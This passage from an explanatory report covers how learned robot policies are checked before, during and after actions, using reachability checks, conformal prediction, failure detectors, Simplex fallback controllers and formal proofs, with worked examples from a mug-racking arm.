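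The fourth step uses matched pairs like those used to correct a simulator's average. A June 2026 proposal for the UN rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. rFpro, which sells such tools, says in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft also requires numerical error estimates and an explanation of any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

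The stated scope matters most for rare events. A manufacturer can compare simulated and real braking when a dummy is moved out from behind a parked bus, but it can't make that comparison for a tornado. Tests with a generated tornado may therefore help engineers find faults, but they are poor evidence that the vehicle has none.

European authorities generally assess drone flights beyond the pilot's sight using a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The operator first works out the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and must provide stronger evidence when the risk is higher. An operator can sometimes use simulation instead of flight tests to show that its emergency procedures work, but must first prove that the simulation is representative for that purpose. For a delivery drone, the simulation would at least need gusts like those on its routes, which the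 operator would have to measure in real flights. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed general rules in August 2025 for flights beyond the pilot's sight, to replace a system of individual permissions. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards.

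## Checking an action before and while it is carried out

Policy A racks 90 per cent of its mugs, but its makers can't tell from that figure which mug it will drop next. To prevent a particular failure, they need the result of a check before the arm acts, or while there is still time to stop it. Such a check has much less information than a trial provides. It must use the current camera images and the proposed action, often within a fraction of a second.

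The makers also have to decide what happens after the verdict. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) lists five options: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person. The paper, by the founder of the company STATE16, also stresses that a policy's confidence in an action is not evidence that the action is safe. If a camera has missed an obstacle, the policy may drive straight at it with high confidence.

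### Can the arm hit anything?

A reachability check calculates every position that the robot and a person could each reach within a given time. If the two sets of positions don't overlap, the robot can't hit the person in that time, whatever the policy does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's hand can move at 2 metres a second and the mug arm needs 0.3 seconds to notice it and stop. The hand can travel 60 centimetres in that time, so the arm may continue if the hand is 80 centimetres from the space the arm will sweep through while stopping, but must brake immediately if it is 50 centimetres away. Wan and colleagues describe a safety layer by Thumm and Althoff that follows this principle, allowing an action only if the arm can stop completely before the person can enter its range. In simulated training, the layer also led to a better policy, because collisions no longer cut attempts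 short.

In reachability-based trajectory design, engineers do the slow part of the calculation in advance, working out where a robot could be while following any movement in a large family, including its tracking errors. During operation, the robot chooses only from movements that avoid the obstacles it has sensed. Every movement ends with the robot braking to a stop, so if no new movement passes this check, the robot finishes the last approved one and stays there.

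This caution causes unnecessary stops, because people rarely thrust a hand at full speed towards a robot. The check also depends on the camera seeing the hand and the brakes working as expected. It can't show whether a mug will slip out of the gripper unless it also models the physics of the grip.

### Rules with a margin

Some rules concern a whole movement rather than one position. Engineers can write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for time conditions such as "always" and "at some point within 60 seconds". A program then computes the margin by which a movement satisfies the rule (a positive score) or breaks it (a negative score).

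Take the rule that a mug must always stay at least 30 centimetres from anyone's face. The margin is

margin = minimum over time of (distance − 30 cm)

If the distances during one movement are 55, 42, 36 and 48 centimetres, the margin is 6 centimetres. If the mug once comes within 28 centimetres, the margin is −2, however far away it was the rest of the time. For a rule about something that must happen at some point, the program uses the largest margin instead of the smallest, because the thing only has to happen once.

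A negative margin in a recording comes too late to help anybody. Lindemann and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, therefore forecast the robot's movement and calculate the margin of the forecast. Since forecasts can be wrong, they use conformal prediction, which widens a forecast by the errors it made on held-out cases. In a simple version for the mug arm:

1. The makers take 99 recorded attempts that they did not use to train the predictor.
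2. For each one, they subtract the actual margin from the forecast margin.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 4 centimetres.
4. In each new attempt, they subtract 4 centimetres from the forecast margin.

A forecast margin of 6 centimetres becomes 2, so the arm continues. A forecast of 3 becomes −1, so it stops.

The correction works for any predictor. If the new attempt comes from the same pool as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. There is therefore a 95 per cent chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the others. A poor predictor has larger errors, so the correction is larger and there are more stops.

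That 95 per cent is an average over attempts from the same pool, so it may not hold for glass mugs, a new kitchen or a retrained policy. If the arm makes a new forecast every second, the makers also have to use the largest error in each recorded attempt. 95 per cent is too low a standard when the arm could hit somebody's face. For a guarantee of 1 in 10,000, the makers need at least 9,999 recorded attempts, which would take the arm almost 20 days.

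### Warning signs inside the policy

A failure detector learns to recognize signs of failure, because nobody can write a rule for every way a robot might drop a mug. It often uses signals that the policy already computes.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses the numbers inside a VLA just before they become an action. A small network converts them into a failure score in less than a millisecond. The researchers train this network on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, labelled only with the final outcome. They use conformal prediction on successful attempts to set an alarm threshold that changes over time. The threshold is meant to limit false alarms, but it gives no guarantee about missed failures.

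The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which would be 50 per cent by guessing. In simulation, the two versions of SAFE averaged 77 and 78 per cent on tasks new to the detector, and the best rival method averaged 74. On a real arm, the better version reached 87 per cent on familiar tasks but only 64 on new ones. That is too low to rely on the detector for a new task without first collecting failures of that task.

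On three of five benchmarks, SAFE also raised more false alarms than the chosen setting was supposed to allow, because the new tasks differed from the ones the team had used to set the threshold.

On one simulated benchmark, SAFE flagged 40 per cent of the failures after just one time step. The robot can hardly have made a mistake by then, so the detector has probably learned to recognise situations in which the policy tends to fail. Such early warnings are useful if the arm can signal for help before it touches anything.

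*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a system that combines two detectors. The first compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. If the policy plans to reach around a bottle on the left, and a moment later on the right, those parts disagree. The detector adds up such disagreements and flags a failure when the total exceeds a threshold. The second detector uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. It can catch a policy whose plans are consistent but which keeps putting the mug in the wrong place.

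The team tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten successful and ten failed attempts.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o watching the video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Sentinel (either one) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

With so few attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for Sentinel's detection rate extends down to 69 per cent, and the interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 45 per cent. The team also set the threshold from only ten successful attempts, which, by the ranking argument above, can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

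The simulated tests show more clearly why Sentinel needs both detectors. When the policy's behaviour stayed consistent as it failed, comparing plans caught only 44 per cent of the failures, while the two detectors together caught 93 per cent. But the times in the table run from the start of the attempt, so they don't show how much warning Sentinel would give. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and doesn't predict them. GPT-4o also took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to stop a mug from falling.

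*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps Sentinel's division of failures into two kinds. Other monitors in Wan and colleagues' survey are designed to need less data. FIPER learns without any recorded failures, and HideAndSeek uses only final outcomes to identify which steps of a failed attempt contained warning signs. Ward and colleagues used the uncertainty of a small world model to detect failures, and caught 3.8 percentage points more than the next-best learned method. All detectors that rely on a model's own signals can miss a failure if those signals look normal.

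### Why half of the alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good attempts. If 10 per cent of attempts fail, as with policy A, then 1,000 attempts give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures | 90 | 10 |
| 900 successes | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 alarms are false. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

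p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, even a small f applies to a very large number of good attempts.

A better policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real. If only 1 per cent of attempts fail, 8 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are real. If the monitor is used to detect a serious failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts, on an arm that racks 200 mugs a day, it will raise about 20 false alarms a day and one real alarm every eight weeks. By the time a real alarm comes, the people responding will probably have stopped taking the alarms seriously.

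The share of attempts that fail in a test matters for the same reason. Half of the attempts in Sentinel's chair test were failures, so 10 of its 11 alarms were correct. If only 10 per cent of attempts had been failures, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have made 53 per cent of the alarms correct.

A monitor with many false alarms can still be worth having. In the table, only 10 of the 820 attempts without an alarm fail, or 1.2 per cent instead of 10. Whether to act on an alarm depends on the costs. Suppose having a person check costs 50 cents and prevents the loss of a 5-dollar mug if the alarm is real. When half of the alarms are real, a check saves 2.50 dollars on average. When 8 per cent are real, it saves about 42 cents, which is less than it costs. A cheaper response, such as pausing for a second look, could still be worthwhile.

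The makers could also use two such monitors. If their errors are independent and the arm stops only when both raise an alarm, 90 per cent of the alarms are real, but the pair catches only 81 per cent of the failures. If the arm stops when either raises an alarm, the pair catches 99 per cent, but only 37 per cent of the alarms are real. Two monitors that use the same camera will often make the same mistakes, so the actual gain is usually smaller.

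### Predicting the result of a proposed action

The arm can predict what an action would do and choose a better one if necessary, instead of looking for signs of trouble. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FOREWARN that does this. In one example, a robot serving a guest shouldn't pick up a cup of water by putting its fingers inside, even if that grip is secure.

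In FOREWARN, the policy proposes several plans. A world model, trained on successes and failures, predicts the result of each plan as a series of internal numbers instead of a video. A vision-language model trained to turn those numbers into descriptions, such as which part of the cup the robot grasps, then uses the descriptions to pick the plan that best fits the task. In tests on a real robot, FOREWARN improved on the original policy by over 30 per cent and did about 40 per cent better than systems in which a vision-language model had to both predict and judge the results.

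Choosing among plans helps only if the policy sometimes proposes a good one. If each of five independent plans has a 40 per cent chance of being good, a perfect chooser would raise the success rate from 40 to 92 per cent, the chance that at least one is good. But FOREWARN always picks the best of the available plans, so if all five are bad, the robot carries out a bad one. Because FOREWARN never refuses to act, a detection rate doesn't apply to it. Picking the plan with the best prediction also favours plans whose outcomes the world model overestimates, as also happens when developers choose checkpoints.

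Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, also let the policy propose several actions, but use no world model. A vision-language model looks at the scene once and draws a path for the gripper on the image. The policy then repeatedly proposes five short movements, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to the path. Scoring them takes less than a millisecond. The method improved the success rates of several policies, but it can't predict that a mug will slip. The path also stays fixed, so it leads to the wrong place if somebody moves the mug.

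Latent safety filters can reject every action the policy proposes. Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise images of failure and a world model to predict the effects of actions. The filter combines them in a value that, in simplified form, satisfies

V(z) = min[ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))]

Here z is the world model's summary of the scene, f(z, a) is the predicted summary after action a, and ℓ(z) is a score that is negative if the scene already shows a failure. V is negative if failure has happened or no sequence of actions can prevent it. For example, V is negative when a full mug hasn't spilled yet but has tilted too far for the arm to prevent a spill. If the policy's action would lead to a negative V, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

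The team used this filter to stop a real arm from spilling the contents of a bag, a failure that would be very hard to describe with a rule about distances. The filter's reachability check is only as good as its classifier and world model. The team would have to count the spills that the filter failed to prevent in real attempts, because a test inside the same world model would repeat its errors. Later versions treat scenes that the world model hasn't seen before as unsafe, which is sensible but will make the arm stop more often in a new kitchen.

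A less demanding check looks only for predictions that are physically impossible. For example, it would reject a prediction that a gripper moves 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second if the real gripper can't exceed 1 metre a second. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested such a check on recordings of a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, with deliberately invalid proposals added. The check stopped 87 to 89 per cent of the invalid proposals with almost no loss of progress. Simply measuring the prediction error separated valid from invalid proposals slightly better, scoring 0.982 against 0.957, where 1 is perfect, but the full check gives a reason for each rejection. An action that passes the check can still fail, because a physically possible movement can miss the object it is meant to grasp.

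### A simple controller that takes over

A check before an action is of little use if the robot has nothing safe to do instead. Engineers often solve this by adding a second controller that is simple enough to verify. On a drone, for example, an advanced controller such as a neural network normally does the flying, while a small program monitors the drone's position and speed. The program switches to the simple controller at the last moment when that controller can still prevent a crash. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture.

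For a drone flying towards a wall, the simple controller may only need to brake and hover. Or's review uses this formula for the stopping distance of a warehouse robot, and it also works as a rough guide for the drone:

d = v × τ + v² / (2a) + margin

v is the speed, τ the delay before braking starts and a the braking deceleration. At 10 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a margin of 1 metre, d is 2 + 10 + 1 = 13 metres. The neural network can fly however it likes until the wall is 13 metres away, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

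But the engineers do have to prove that the simple controller can stop the drone, and the proof relies on the deceleration they assumed. If a tailwind reduces that deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 14.5 metres to stop, even without the margin. The switch works as designed, but the drone still hits the wall at about 3.5 metres a second.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues built a system of this kind for a surveillance drone in *SOTER* (2019). In about 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers took control and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times because the computer didn't run the safe controller in time after the software had switched to it. The team suggested using an operating system that guarantees when each program runs.

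### Did the action have its effect?

A command can finish exactly as ordered without having the intended effect. For example, a gripper may close at the right point and speed, without an error, and the robot may report "grasp complete" while the mug is still on the counter.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates four checks that software should make after each action: whether the robot accepted the command, whether the movement has ended, whether it had the intended physical effect, and whether the result is what the user wanted. In one of the paper's examples, a grasping program reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The handle had hidden the chosen grasp point, so repeating the command would probably fail. The robot instead looks from another side and tries a different grip.

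The correct result of a check can become out of date. A robot that has grasped a cup may drop it on the way to the table, so the software shouldn't treat the earlier grasp as proof that the robot is still holding the cup. If a user changes the instruction while the arm is moving, the software also has to confirm that the arm has stopped before it sends a conflicting command.

The mug arm therefore needs an observation of the mug that doesn't come from the program that moved it. The arm could lift the mug two centimetres and use the wrist camera to check that it has left the counter. If it hasn't, the arm can easily open its fingers and try again. After the arm places the mug, a second camera can check that it is upright, and a switch under the rack can detect its weight. If a judge model reads the camera images, its errors matter here as they do in scoring trials.

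Checks after each stage of a task can prevent harm in later stages, but not harm caused during the stage itself. They are therefore more useful for catching a missed grasp than for preventing a swing towards somebody's face.

### What a formal proof covers

Several of these checks already involve proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making proof the basis of AI safety more generally. Their framework has three parts:

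- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It can be hand-written or learned.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

The proof may give a probability instead of a certainty, for example

P_M(harm) ≤ ε

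where M is the world model. For the mug arm, M could describe the motors, the brakes and the fastest possible movement of a person's hand. The specification could be that the moving arm never touches a person, and the verifier would have to show that this holds for everything that can happen in M.

The result applies to M, not to the kitchen. If the real probability of harm can be up to δ higher than the one in the model, then

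P_real(harm) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose the makers prove that ε is at most 1 in a million, but can show only that δ is at most 1 in 1,000. The real limit is then about 1 in 1,000, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it. If they can measure δ only by running complete attempts, they need about 3,000 clean trials, which would establish nearly the same limit without a proof.

Existing robot proofs also depend on their assumptions, sometimes at more than one point. Wan and colleagues give the example of a filter by So and colleagues that, in theory, makes any policy safe. The theorem is about an exact mathematical function, but the robot uses a neural network that approximates it. The guarantee applies to the network only after a further verification step, which the experiments did not include. Later work by Tan and colleagues supplies that step, but the proof would still assume that the equations for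 the robot's movement are correct.

Andrew Dickson makes the critics' case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof about symbols does not guarantee what happens in the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model accurately. He adds that nobody can measure the starting state of a real scene completely enough for a strong proof. The specification is also hard to write. "Never touch a person" is easy to write as a rule but would prevent the arm from handing anyone a mug, and nobody knows how to write "do no harm" as a formula.

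Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as the world model. They argue that the model can be deliberately cautious and cover a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof then holds as long as reality stays within that range. A monitor can compare the model with sensor readings and switch to a safe fallback if the two disagree. They also argue that testing alone can't provide the high level of assurance that very capable AI systems will need.

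This reply is convincing for the arm's brakes. The makers can measure the stopping distance thousands of times without involving a person, add a generous margin and use the result in every later proof. They don't need 3,000 complete attempts to do this, so the comparison with testing is much weaker here. The reply is less convincing for a wet mug. A range of friction values wide enough to be safe may include some at which no grip works, in which case the verifier would reject every plan. Nobody has yet built a world model that would make such a proof meaningful for an AI system that acts through millions of people.

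The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up, began with £59 million and three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025, the agency dropped a planned £18 million grant for an organisation that would have developed the machine learning, and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools, partly because general AI models were improving quickly.
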